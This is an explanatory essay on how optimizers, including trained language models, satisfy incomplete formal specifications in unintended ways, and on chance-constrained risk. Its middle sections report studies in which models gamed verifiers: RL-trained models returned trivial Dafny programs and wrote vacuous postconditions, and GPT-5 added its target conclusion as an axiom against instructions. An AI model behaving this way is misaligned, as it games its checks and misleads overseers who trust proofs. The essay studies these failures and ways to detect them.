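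Arbital lists three preconditions for this problem. The system must be searching for whatever achieves its goal, so that it can use a similar option when the first becomes unavailable. The range of options must be too complicated for people to describe all the relevant similar ones. And the system must lack an exact definition of what people value. The problem does not arise in noughts and crosses, where anyone can check every square and confirm that none is nearly equivalent to the centre.

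The reservoir controller has only 30 numbers to choose, so its problem is closer to noughts and crosses than to the happiness example. If engineers limit only rises in the release, the controller can still cut it from 400 to 50 m³/s overnight and strand fish in shallow pools, but one more clause limiting falls prevents this.

Whether patching works also depends on how quickly harm happens. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people who regularly replace an incomplete objective can get steady improvement from a robot if it wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often they do so. Operators could correct a gradual loss of fish after a monthly review, but not a surge that drowns campers in minutes.

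*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explores a way to make each patch cover more. In its example, a cleaning robot that may not break white vases breaks a blue one, then a red one, and gets a new rule each time. The post suggests that the robot should treat these rules as examples of a general rule against breaking vases, and learn that rule. One commenter objects that real patches are rarely so narrow, since a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase does not conclude that he may break other vases. Another recalls Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, which several times found nearby strategies after rule changes in a naval wargame.

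Dalrymple and colleagues also allow formal specifications to use neural networks to define terms that are hard to define by hand. This may cover cases nobody listed, but the proof then shows only that the system complies with the network's version of the concept, and an optimizer may find options that the network misclassifies. An alternative, which Arbital recommends, is to permit only approved kinds of strategy instead of forbidding bad ones. For the reservoir, engineers might accept only schedules that resemble past ones, which would exclude most surprises but also any better schedule that nobody has tried.

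### Contracts with missing terms

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts for decades. A complete contingent contract would specify what an agent receives for every action in every state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why such contracts are practically impossible. People cannot think of every contingency, and drafting terms for the ones they do think of takes time and money. Courts cannot verify some of the relevant facts. Parties may also leave terms open because they expect to know more later. The paper finds a parallel for each of these reasons in the design of objectives for AI systems, and concludes that misspecification is routine, predictable and largely unavoidable.

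Contracts still work because other institutions fill the gaps. The paper's example is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It has no terms for rotten peas, which the buyer probably does not intend to pay for, or for a hurricane that destroys the crop. Courts and customs can supply the missing terms, and people usually anticipate this when they decide how to behave. A supplier who reads the contract literally risks a lawsuit and a bad reputation.

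A verifier has no equivalent, because it checks only the clauses that engineers wrote. Laws still apply to the company that owns the dam, so the company has a reason to look for missing clauses. But this affects the schedule only if somebody at the company examines it before the gates open, or adds the company's liability to the objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that can infer implied terms as people do. A system that did this well could work with a less complete formal specification, but people would have to trust its judgement, which the guaranteed safe approach was designed to avoid.

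### Forbidding only catastrophe

Dalrymple answers that a specification need not describe everything people value. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, he proposes specifying the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps a handful of bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water. This would give humanity more time to work on the harder problem of instilling good values in AI systems.

The proposal needs far less information than a full account of value, because the specification does not have to rank acceptable outcomes. It can forbid many harmless plans, as long as it forbids all the catastrophic ones and leaves at least one useful plan. Dalrymple and colleagues call such rules conservative, because satisfying them is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Neth's example supports the idea, since a floor limits the damage even when the objective ignores an attribute completely. Some catastrophes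 also have simple physical descriptions, so a specification can forbid a lethal concentration of a gas in the air without defining a good life.

Dalrymple adds several measures to reduce the incentive to exploit gaps in the specification. The system's score would have a cap, so that it could not gain by pursuing ever greater certainty of success. The score would cover the system's actions as well as their results, so that a good result would not justify every way of reaching it. It would also penalize divergence from what would happen if no powerful AI system acted. Each plan would run for a limited time, after which people could change course. AI systems would help to write the specifications, and people would study simulated consequences to find safety properties they had forgotten.

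For this to suffice, the forbidden set must include every catastrophe that a permitted plan could cause, and the modellers must be able to describe each one as physical events. Dalrymple accepts that this will take much effort. The tasks must also be achievable within these limits, and people must survive in good enough condition to correct mistakes when a plan ends.

Critics in the discussion below the post doubt that the list of catastrophes can avoid questions of value. One cites AI-driven persuasion that leaves everyone effectively insane. A specification that forbids this would have to distinguish manipulation from good argument, which seems to require an account of what people value or how they should reason. Dalrymple replies that the system would offer only proofs that its plans meet the specification, and would never argue about what people ought to want. He adds that the penalty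 on divergence would steer its plans away from propaganda, and that the model would represent human behaviour as highly uncertain, so trying to control people would not reduce the penalty. He treats deliberate use of the system for propaganda as a separate problem of misuse.

The critic then asks how Dalrymple would define divergence. Any useful plan changes the future in many ways, and the definition must permit those changes while excluding propaganda. Another participant suggests that short time limits would make a plan less likely to involve changing people's values, but still expects some interference. The disagreement is about whether a physical measure of change can separate harmful influence from ordinary side effects. If it cannot, defining divergence involves some of the same difficulty as specifying human values.

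Another critic argues that the model of the world would be too large to verify. Dalrymple agrees that existing methods probably will not scale, but he points out that a bound can be sound without being tight. If the bound is too loose to justify a plan, the plan is never used, and the result is "a flop rather than a foom". This is a good answer to the worry that proofs will fail, but it does not address plans that are proved to meet an incomplete specification.

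Even a specification that ruled out every catastrophe would still permit lesser harms. A reservoir controller forbidden to destroy a town could still endanger a campsite with a sudden surge of water, and its owners would need to add further clauses to prevent that. The penalty for diverging from human operators might discourage the surge, since they usually open the gates gradually, but only if the definition of divergence includes how much the release changes from day to day.

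## Recorded cases of formal specifications met in unintended ways

The campsite example is invented, but since at least the 1990s engineers have reported real systems that met their specifications in unintended ways. Some of these specifications had accidental weaknesses that nothing exploited, while others had weaknesses that a search or training process exploited. The exploited weaknesses are the direct evidence that optimization makes incomplete specifications dangerous, and the unexploited ones suggest how much an optimizer could find.

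### Vacuous truth in model checking

A model checker is a verifier that examines every possible run of a design, such as a circuit. A typical property to check is that every request eventually gets a response:

G(request → F response)

Here G means "at all times" and F means "now or at some later time". An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so this property is vacuously true of any design in which no request ever occurs.

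Suppose the reservoir's engineers add the clause G(campers → rise ≤ 150), which limits the daily rise in the release to 150 m³/s whenever a warden reports campers downstream. If someone forgot to connect the warden's reports to the world model, "campers" is false in every run. The verifier then accepts the jump from 50 to 400 m³/s, although anyone reading the specification would think it protects the campsite.

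Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (1997), who verified hardware at IBM, described the problem in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas*. In their experience, about 20 percent of properties held vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design, and each vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. They proposed testing whether each part of a formula affects the result. For the reservoir, the tool would replace "rise ≤ 150" with "false" and check the new clause, G(campers → false), which means campers never appear. If this clause also holds, the original held vacuously; otherwise, the tool can show the engineers a run in which campers are present and the limit applies.

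### Controllers that break their own assumptions

In reactive synthesis, software automatically constructs a controller from a specification. Few controllers can succeed in every environment, so the specification usually has the form A → G, meaning that if the environment meets assumption A, the controller must deliver guarantee G. A controller can satisfy this formula either by delivering G or by making A false.

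Suppose the reservoir supplies a farm downstream, and the farm can open its intake only when the river is low. The specification is GF open → GF deliver, where GF means "again and again, forever". If the farm keeps opening its intake, the controller must keep delivering water. A controller that holds the river permanently high prevents the farm from opening its intake. The assumption GF open is then false, so the controller satisfies the specification without delivering any water.

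Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) report in *Environmentally-Friendly GR(1) Synthesis* that synthesis tools often produce strategies of this kind. GR(1) is a widely used class of specifications whose assumptions and guarantees include conditions that must hold again and again. They add a requirement that the controller always leave the environment able to meet its assumptions. Their algorithm finds such controllers with the same asymptotic complexity as the standard method.

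These tools search for any strategy that makes the formula true, which is enough to produce an unintended solution even though they do not maximize revenue or anything else. The remedy works well because a single general condition rules out the whole class of unintended strategies, but no comparable condition would supply a missing clause about surges.

### Verified programs with little to verify

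A program's specification usually has a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of its output. Dafny programmers write postconditions after the keyword "ensures". If they write none, Dafny still checks basic properties such as termination, but it can accept the program without proving anything about its output.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often this happens in code written by a language model. They rebuilt a pipeline by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025) that solves programming problems in Dafny and then converts the solutions to Python. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, they generated ten programs for each problem in three benchmarks, including HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. They graded the programs at three levels:

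- Level 1: Dafny accepts the program.
- Level 2: the program also has at least one postcondition.
- Level 3: at least one postcondition names a function or predicate (a true-or-false condition) from a separate specification file.

| Benchmark | Programs | Level 1, share of all programs | Level 2, share of accepted programs | Level 3, share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
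| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

A report that the pipeline "verified" 99.1 percent of its HumanEval programs would therefore be true but very misleading. The figures are not evidence of gaming, though, because the model was following an example in its prompt. The prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original pipeline, shows a method with no postcondition and a list of expected results, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Most of the model's programs also worked, with 92.6 percent passing HumanEval's standard tests, but the proofs did little to ensure this.

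A toy example in the paper shows what the levels can and cannot detect. A method should return the largest number in a list. In one version, the specification file defines a maximum correctly, but the method has no postcondition using that definition, so Dafny never has to prove that the result is a maximum. This version fails at Level 3. In another version, the postcondition uses the definition, but the definition accepts any number that is at least zero. A method that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies this definition and passes all three levels.

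Vempaty and colleagues also warn that a missing link to the specification file does not prove that a postcondition is vacuous. For example, the postcondition r == 2 * x, written directly in a method that doubles a number, describes the correct output exactly but still fails at Level 3.

The same team built its own pipeline, which rejects any component that fails at Level 3. In a version that produces Rust code, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs on one benchmark (11 percent) and 229 of 1,545 on another (15 percent) still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures could come from errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust. Of the 1,316 verified programs that passed the hidden tests on the second benchmark, only 535 also had preconditions and postconditions that passed their own tests, so the specification was often wrong even when the code was right.

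### Mistakes by people and by models

People also write faulty specifications, even when they are experts preparing a benchmark. CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 tasks in Lean, asks an AI system to write a specification and prove it equivalent to a human-written reference. The system must then write a program and prove that it meets the reference. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) describes an audit in which three AI agents attempted every task and reported any faults they found. The audit concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding.

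In 48 of the 80 tasks, the writer expressed the idea incorrectly in Lean, and in another 21 the writer misread the task. The most common Lean mistake, found in 15 tasks, was writing "and" instead of "if ... then". This turns "if the input is valid, the output is sorted" into "the input is valid and the output is sorted", which no program can satisfy when the input is invalid.

Someone will probably notice a specification that is too strict, because it blocks correct programs, but one that is too weak lets wrong programs through with valid proofs. The agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 proved programs correct against flawed reference specifications in 34, 33 and 24 tasks respectively, more often when the flaw weakened the reference. The specifications the agents wrote themselves were better. Across several runs, the Claude agent produced an acceptable reading of the task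 in 159 of 161 cases, according to its own assessments, which Sosso and colleagues inspected and found reliable.

AI-written specifications did worse on harder problems. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The models had to turn each problem's description into a formal specification for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8 percent of the tasks, followed by GPT-5.3-Codex at 57.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 at 51.1 percent. Three open models scored between 21.5 and 25.5 percent.

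Misunderstanding the problem does not explain many of these failures. The researchers also had GPT-5.3-Codex's ordinary Python solutions to 187 of the problems it had specified wrongly, and 153 of those solutions were correct. A model may therefore write a specification that permits incorrect programs even when it can write a correct program itself.

In November 2025, Harmonic's AI prover Aristotle proved a Lean version of problem 124 from a list of Paul Erdős's questions. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that the statement lacked a condition that made the original question hard, and that without it the claim follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. The omission went back to Erdős's papers. The proof was valid but left the harder question unanswered.

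### Weaknesses that training found

None of the mistakes so far required an AI system to look for a weakness. Reinforcement learning changes this, because it makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned a reward. If the reward depends on a verifier, training favors any program the verifier accepts.

For an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for given specifications. A program earned full reward if Dafny verified it and partial reward if it only compiled. On held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 2.2 percent of the maximum to a peak of 58.1 percent. The run made about 200,000 calls to the verifier.

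Tan then read some of the programs. In one task, about packing cowbells, the postcondition required only that the result be at least zero. The trained model returned 0, which Dafny correctly verified even though it does not solve the problem. In another task, about the area of a farm, the specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, a·b − a − b + 1. The model called the helper and returned its result.

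Both shortcuts count as specification gaming, but only the cowbell program would mislead a user who trusted the proof, because it gives wrong answers. The farm program gives right answers, and its only fault is that the model avoided the exercise that the training was supposed to provide.

There is little evidence about how common this was. Tan based the diagnosis on five tasks whose outputs the training software logged at each checkpoint, so it does not establish how much of the rise in reward came from weak specifications. Some of the gain probably came from the model learning to write valid Dafny. The logged outputs did become short and repetitive during training, which is consistent with the model having settled on a few shortcuts.

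The weak specifications were unintentional. Tan's tasks came from a collection of 12,504 specifications presented in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). Language models had produced some of them by translating tasks from ordinary descriptions or other languages. A language model compared each translation with its source, and the researchers inspected a random sample. They found a handful of specifications that trivial programs could satisfy. Some had lost content in translation, and in others the original human-written specification was incomplete. Bursuc and colleagues kept faulty tasks in the published collection because repairing specifications is part of verification work, but they excluded those that failed their quality checks from their own experiments.

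In response, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 score every Dafny task in the collection for faithfulness to its description, leaked answers and difficulty. The filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. When Tan repeated the training on these, the reward on held-out tasks peaked at 24.7 percent and ended at 9.7 percent. The drop from 58.1 percent cannot be attributed entirely to the removal of loopholes, because the filter also removed easy tasks and the new run used a different mix of sources and a different output format.

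Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) reverse the setup in *Re:Form*, where the program is fixed and the model writes its specification. They first trained models on examples and then used reinforcement learning, with a reward when Dafny could verify the specification against the program. The easiest way to earn this reward is to write a specification that requires very little of the program. The trained models' specifications included postconditions such as `500 <= 5000` and `"abc" == "abc"`, which are true of any program.

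To measure quality, the researchers compared each specification with a reference that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. A generated specification counts as at least as strong as the reference if Dafny can prove two implications:

- Pre_ref → Pre_gen, so it covers every input that the reference covers.
- Pre_ref → (Post_gen → Post_ref), so on those inputs its promise about the output includes everything the reference promises.

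Before reinforcement learning, 62.9 percent of the largest model's specifications verified and 34.2 percent were at least as strong as the reference. Training with the reward for verification raised the share that verified to 92.6 percent, but the share at least as strong as the reference rose only to 37.3 percent. Yan and colleagues call this pattern likely reward hacking. When they added a reward for passing the two implications, 85.9 percent of specifications verified and 55.3 percent were at least as strong as the reference. Rewarding strength directly therefore corrected much of the problem with a modest drop in the share that verified, but it required a reference for every program.

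In the same paper, the researchers conclude that cheating is rare and that the main obstacle is the difficulty of writing strong specifications that a verifier can prove. They examined 115 failures of a smaller model and found 60 specifications that were too weak, 51 that Dafny could not verify and only 4 that were trivial, such as "ensures true". Their conclusion is fair for that model, but the model had trained with the additional reward, which gives no credit for trivial specifications. The low count therefore mostly indicates that the reward worked, and does not show how often trivial specifications appear without it.

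### Models that did not exploit the gap

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against routine gaming. The study gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems, each with several premises and a conclusion in English. The models had to translate the premises into Lean axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then prove or refute the theorem. They had an obvious opportunity to game the task because Lean checks the proof but not the translation, so a model could prove anything by inventing a convenient axiom.

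The researchers tried to provoke this. In one condition, they told the model which answer to prove, running each problem once with "true" and once with "false". A faithful translation should allow at most one of these proofs, so proving both reveals an inconsistency. In another condition, the prompt also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. In every condition, the model could report that it had no proof.

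Both models usually took that option. When they were free to choose their answer and gave a definite one, it was right 94 to 98 percent of the time. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 examine 124 wrong answers from all the conditions, and it classified 95 as resting on a faithful translation. The hint raised the share of unfaithful translations among the wrong answers from 16 to 35 percent, but the counts were small, with 12 cases without the hint and 17 with it. Kim and colleagues conclude that there was no systematic gaming, but note that their methods can miss unfaithful translations.

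The results changed when the researchers split the work into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then received them back with instructions to add a proof and change nothing else. GPT-5 broke this rule by adding axioms in 107 of 909 attempts. In 59 of the 105 cases they classified, it had added the conclusion it was supposed to prove as an axiom. This happened mostly after an earlier proof attempt had failed. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise in the first stage in a way that made the proof easy.

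Both patterns appeared in one problem, where the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs another rule linking Tokyo to those Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already referred to the last summer Olympics, which made the theorem trivial. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, failed to find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then reported its answer as "uncertain" rather than presenting the invented axiom as a real proof.

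A simple comparison of the two stages catches an added axiom but not a mistranslation in the first stage. A pipeline that separates the specification from the proof should therefore check that the specification is unchanged, and someone must still judge whether the original specification was right.

The audit of CLEVER also found AI agents that reported defects. The agents had instructions to flag any task that a bug made impossible. While trying to prove programs correct, the Claude agent raised 48 such flags. In 42 of them it blamed the reference specification, and the full audit also found a fault in each of those tasks.

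These findings are compatible with those of Tan and of Yan and colleagues. Kim's models and the CLEVER agents had prompts that gave them a legitimate way to report failure, and neither study trained them on the verifier's results. In the two studies that did train on those results, shortcuts became common enough to notice. The models, languages and tasks all differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training. Still, exploitation appeared most clearly where selection for passing the verifier was strongest, as the argument about permitted harm predicts.

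### Methods for detecting weak specifications

Beer's method of replacing parts of a formula finds parts that make no difference, but it misses those that make some difference but not enough. For example, the cowbell postcondition, which requires a result of at least zero, is not vacuous because a program that returned −1 would violate it.

Level 3 of the test by Vempaty and colleagues is even quicker, taking less than a hundredth of a second per component, because it only looks up names. It catches specifications that nobody connected to the program, but it accepts a predicate that is always true and rejects good postconditions that a programmer wrote directly in the method.

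A more informative test checks whether the specification rejects wrong answers. Agarwal and colleagues convert each specification into an ordinary Rust function that returns true or false, then run it on valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and incorrect outputs. In their example, a program must find the first position of 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. The correct answer is 1, counting from zero. A specification that requires only that the chosen position contain 20 also accepts 3, so testing it with 3 shows that it is too weak.

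Many of their wrong answers come from Codeforces "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 76.6 percent of tasks when the tests included only valid inputs and correct outputs, and 57.8 percent when they also included invalid inputs and incorrect outputs. Almost a fifth of its specifications therefore accepted all the valid inputs and correct outputs but also accepted at least one invalid input or incorrect output. The method misses any fault that the tests don't reveal.

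When no contestants have supplied wrong answers, researchers can generate them by altering correct programs. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed operators in correct Python programs from HumanEval, for example turning a plus into a minus. When a changed program gave a different output, they used that output as a wrong answer that the specification should reject. They collected ten wrong answers for each problem. The specifications were written in Rocq, a proof assistant, where a specification accepts an answer if someone can prove that the answer satisfies it. A language model first judged whether the specification accepted each wrong answer, and tried to prove that it did only if it had judged so. A successful proof showed that the specification was too weak.

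All 107 specifications that accepted every correct answer also passed this test. Yang and colleagues suggest that short programs leave little room for a specification to be too permissive, and that hundreds of correct examples per problem already constrain it. This is encouraging, but it seems at odds with the Codeforces results. Swapping operators may produce cruder mistakes than a contestant looking for a loophole would, and the Codeforces problems are harder.

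The test can also miss specifications that accept wrong answers. A successful proof is reliable, but a failed attempt may mean either that the specification rejects the answer or that the prover is too weak to find a proof that exists. The best prover in the study could confirm all the correct answers for only 30.5 percent of the human-written reference specifications, although experts had reviewed every specification. A prover that often fails to confirm correct answers will also fail to expose some specifications that accept wrong ones. If the model wrongly judges that a weak specification rejects the wrong answers, it attempts no proof, and the test misses that specification too.

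Comparison with a trusted reference covers all inputs at once, but it carries over any error in the reference, which in CLEVER could have happened in half the tasks. It can also succeed for an empty reason. CLEVER treats specifications P and Q as equivalent if, for every program f,

(∀x P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x Q(f, x)).

Two specifications, P and Q, can be defined as equivalent if every program that satisfies P on all inputs also satisfies Q on all inputs, and vice versa. If no program can satisfy either specification, they meet this definition however different they are. Sosso and colleagues found two equivalence proofs that succeeded for this reason. They recommend comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring an example program that satisfies each one.

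Language models can review specifications without references or test cases, but they miss many errors. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own specifications that had failed the Codeforces tests, it approved 49. In the study by Kim and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 served as the judge and missed a translation error that turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores.

For the reservoir, engineers could mutate a safe schedule by moving water from one day to another, then ask experts which results are dangerous. If the verifier accepts a dangerous one, the specification needs another clause. Randomly altered schedules rarely resemble the one an optimizer would select, so the engineers should also run the optimizer and have experts examine the schedule it selects before any gate opens. Tan's training run was in effect such a test, and it found weak specifications that earlier checks had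 missed. But experts would have to recognize the harm from the schedule alone, and a loss of oxygen downstream is much harder to spot there than a sudden surge.

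## How optimizers spend a permitted probability of failure

The reservoir's specification permits one failure in a thousand months. The optimizer's schedule uses all of that allowance, while the cautious engineer's schedule, which has a planned peak of 94 m, uses about a millionth of it.

Control engineers call this kind of limit a chance constraint. It requires the probability of failure to be at most δ, the risk budget. An individual chance constraint applies to each time step separately, whereas a joint one limits the probability of any failure from start to finish. The reservoir's constraint is joint, because one day above 100 m makes the whole month a failure.

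An expected-cost constraint gives every run a cost C and requires the average, E[C], to be at most d. A chance constraint is the special case in which a failed run has cost 1, any other run has cost 0, and d equals δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another link between the two. If each unsafe time step has cost 1 and the expected total is at most δ, then the probability of at least one unsafe step is also at most δ, because it cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. This version is stricter than the chance constraint, since a run with ten unsafe steps adds ten times as much to the expected total as an equally likely run with one.

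A larger budget of either kind is worth money. At a planned peak of 96.91 m, raising the peak increases monthly revenue at a rate of $100,000 per metre and failure probability by 0.34 percentage points per metre. Another 0.01 percentage points of permitted risk would therefore be worth about $3,000 a month to the operator. Leaving permitted risk unused would lose revenue, so the optimizer uses all of it and the limit becomes an active constraint.

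### Taking risk where it pays most

When a joint limit on the probability of failure covers many steps, the planner can choose how to divide the risk between them. *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) gives the example of a racing car whose chance of hitting a wall during the race must stay below 0.1 percent. Driving close to the wall saves a lot of time at a corner and almost none on a straight, so a good driver keeps a wide margin on the straights and takes the risk at the corner.

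Their algorithm, Iterative Risk Allocation, does the same for any plan. It relies on Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the probabilities of failure at each step. If the steps' shares of risk add up to at most δ, the plan therefore meets the joint limit. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide δ equally among the steps.
2. Convert each step's share into a safety margin, and find the best plan that respects all the margins.
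3. Where the plan stays clear of a margin, take back part of the unused risk.
4. Give that risk to the steps where the plan touches its margin, and return to step 2.

Each round loosens only the margins that were holding the plan back, so the result never gets worse.

Ono and Williams tested the algorithm on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to travel as close to the seafloor as possible, with at most a 5 percent chance of hitting it. An older, more conservative method produced a plan with an average altitude of 99.3 m and less than a 0.001 percent chance of collision. Iterative Risk Allocation lowered the average altitude to 55.2 m and raised the chance of collision to 3.7 percent. It probably stayed below 5 percent because Boole's inequality overstates the joint risk. A third method, which represented the disturbances by only 20 random samples, reached 51.1 m but had an 8.5 percent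 chance of collision. Ono and Williams's *Iterative Risk Allocation* (2008) reports similar results for 237 randomly generated control problems. The algorithm used 3.8 of the permitted 5 percent on average, and the conservative method needed almost four times as much control effort.

Suppose the reservoir's forecast errors in four successive weeks are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1 m. Dividing the budget equally would allow a planned level of 96.52 m every week. If a full reservoir is valuable only in the week when prices are high, the optimizer will plan about 96.91 m for that week and perhaps 95 m for the other three, which together use less than a thousandth of the budget. Nearly all of the month's flood risk then falls in one week. If that week includes a public holiday and the campsite is full, the risk is highest when the most people are in the water's path. A separate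 risk limit for each week would prevent this, at some cost in revenue.

### Randomizing between safe and dangerous policies

Suppose a controller can follow a safe policy worth 10, which never fails, or a dangerous policy worth 100, which fails with probability 0.1. If the permitted probability of failure, δ, is 0.001, the dangerous policy exceeds it by a factor of a hundred. But the controller can choose between the two at random, following the dangerous policy with probability p. Its probability of failure is then 0.1p, so p can be as high as 0.01. The expected value is 10(1 − p) + 100p, or 10 + 90p, which reaches 10.9 at p = 0.01.

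The best permitted policy therefore runs the dangerous policy in about one month out of a hundred, chosen at random. In such a month, people downstream face a 10 percent chance of disaster. The verifier accepts the combined policy because the risk before the random choice is exactly 0.1 percent.

Solutions like this are common in constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), a standard model in which an agent moves between states, collects rewards and must keep its expected total cost within a limit. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) recounts a 1996 result by Feinberg and Shwartz that, with one constraint, there is an optimal policy that chooses randomly between two actions in at most one state and is deterministic everywhere else.

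In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023), Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues proved a similar result for joint chance constraints. They represent each policy as a point with two coordinates, its expected cost and its probability of staying safe. Choosing randomly between policies gives a weighted average of their points, and in two dimensions the best average needs at most two of them. An optimal controller can therefore choose randomly between two deterministic policies at the start and follow the chosen one from then on.

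These policies must also track whether the system has already left the safe region. Once it has, the run counts as a failure whatever happens next, so the optimal policy from then on minimizes only cost. A reservoir controller that exceeded 100 m on day 5 would then lower the level only if doing so reduced cost. Schmid and colleagues warn that optimal policies can be "controversial" when every safe action has a high cost, because they may then choose actions that will probably lead to failure.

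Randomizing doesn't help when each further improvement in performance requires more additional risk than the last, as with the reservoir's planned peak. A single intermediate peak performs better on average than a random choice between a low and a high one with the same total risk. Randomizing is more attractive for all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to postpone a spillway inspection.

Deterministic policies can also exceed a limit in some runs, despite evidence that they will, and compensate in others. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover that must keep its expected wheel damage to at most 5. The rover can take either of two tunnels, and the more rewarding one may be rocky. Half the time, the rover's sensor indicates rocks and the expected damage in that tunnel is 8. Otherwise it is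 2. The average is 5, so the optimal policy always takes this tunnel, even after the sensor indicates rocks, when the other tunnel would keep the expected damage within the limit. The paper calls this behavior "stochastic self-destruction".

Its remedy is to apply the limit again after every observation, so that the cost so far plus the expected future cost never exceeds it. In six test problems, a standard solver for the original constraint broke this stricter rule in 36 to 75 percent of runs, and the new algorithm never did. In the five problems where the standard solver earned a positive reward, the new algorithm earned between 2 and 39 percent less. Some of that loss probably came from a less efficient search, since the new algorithm also earned less on one larger problem when the limit was too loose to matter.

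The stricter rule also removes the advantage of randomizing. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) shows that a safe action cannot compensate for a dangerous one when every reachable state must satisfy the constraint. Forbidding randomness alone would not have stopped the rover, and it makes planning harder. According to *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024), finding the best deterministic policy under an expected-cost or chance constraint is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The paper gives an efficient method for finding nearly optimal deterministic policies.

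### Counting small and large failures alike

A chance constraint treats a water level of 100.1 m, which might flood a few fields, the same as one of 104 m, which might destroy the dam. Banks have a similar problem with value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio has only a small probability α of exceeding over a given period. A cap on value-at-risk is a chance constraint on losses.

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, studied an investor who maximizes the expected utility of final wealth under such a cap, with at most a probability α of ending below a set floor. In good markets, the investor behaves much like one with no cap. In moderately bad markets, the investor holds enough protection to finish exactly at the floor. In the worst markets, which have a total probability of exactly α, the investor has no protection. Those outcomes are the most expensive to insure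 against, and making a loss smaller doesn't help satisfy the cap unless it keeps wealth from ending below the floor.

Protection against moderate losses costs money, so the investor ends up with less in the worst markets than an investor without a cap. For a standard family of utility functions and a standard model of prices, Basak and Shapiro prove that these extreme losses are, in expectation, at least as large with the cap as without it. The difference in their numerical examples was a modest 1 to 10 percent.

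The result also depends on how prices move. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2013) added sudden jumps to the price model and found that the investor moved closer to full insurance, which reduced the problem. Basak and Shapiro's model also predicts that capped investors make falling markets more volatile, but *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* (Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg) used a related model and found that such investors tend to reduce volatility.

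Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected size of the shortfall below the floor instead. An investor under this rule still accepts some loss in the worst markets, but less than an investor with no rule would. In many of their examples, losses in those markets were two to ten times as large under the value-at-risk cap as under this rule.

### Conditional value-at-risk

A similar repair is to limit the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. With a planned peak of 96.91 m, the worst 0.1 percent of months have an average peak of 100.28 m under the model. If the specification required this average to be at most 100 m, the highest permitted planned peak would be 96.63 m, and the operator would lose about $28,000 a month.

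Suppose keeping an emergency spillway closed saves water and does not change the chance of the water level exceeding 100 m, but raises the average peak in those cases to 104 m. This plan satisfies the chance constraint but violates the CVaR limit.

Because CVaR is an average, it can permit an extreme outcome if the other bad outcomes are mild. If the average loss in the ten worst runs out of a hundred is limited to 25, nine of those losses could be 10 and the tenth 160. CVaR also depends on how loss is defined. If loss is defined as flood height, CVaR may understate the damage, which can grow much faster than height. Estimating CVaR for rare events takes a lot of data, since a thousand simulated months contain on average only one from the worst 0.1 percent. Basak and Shapiro note that controlling the size of losses fully would require limits on every moment of their distribution, of which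 the mean is only the first.

### How closely trained agents keep to their limits

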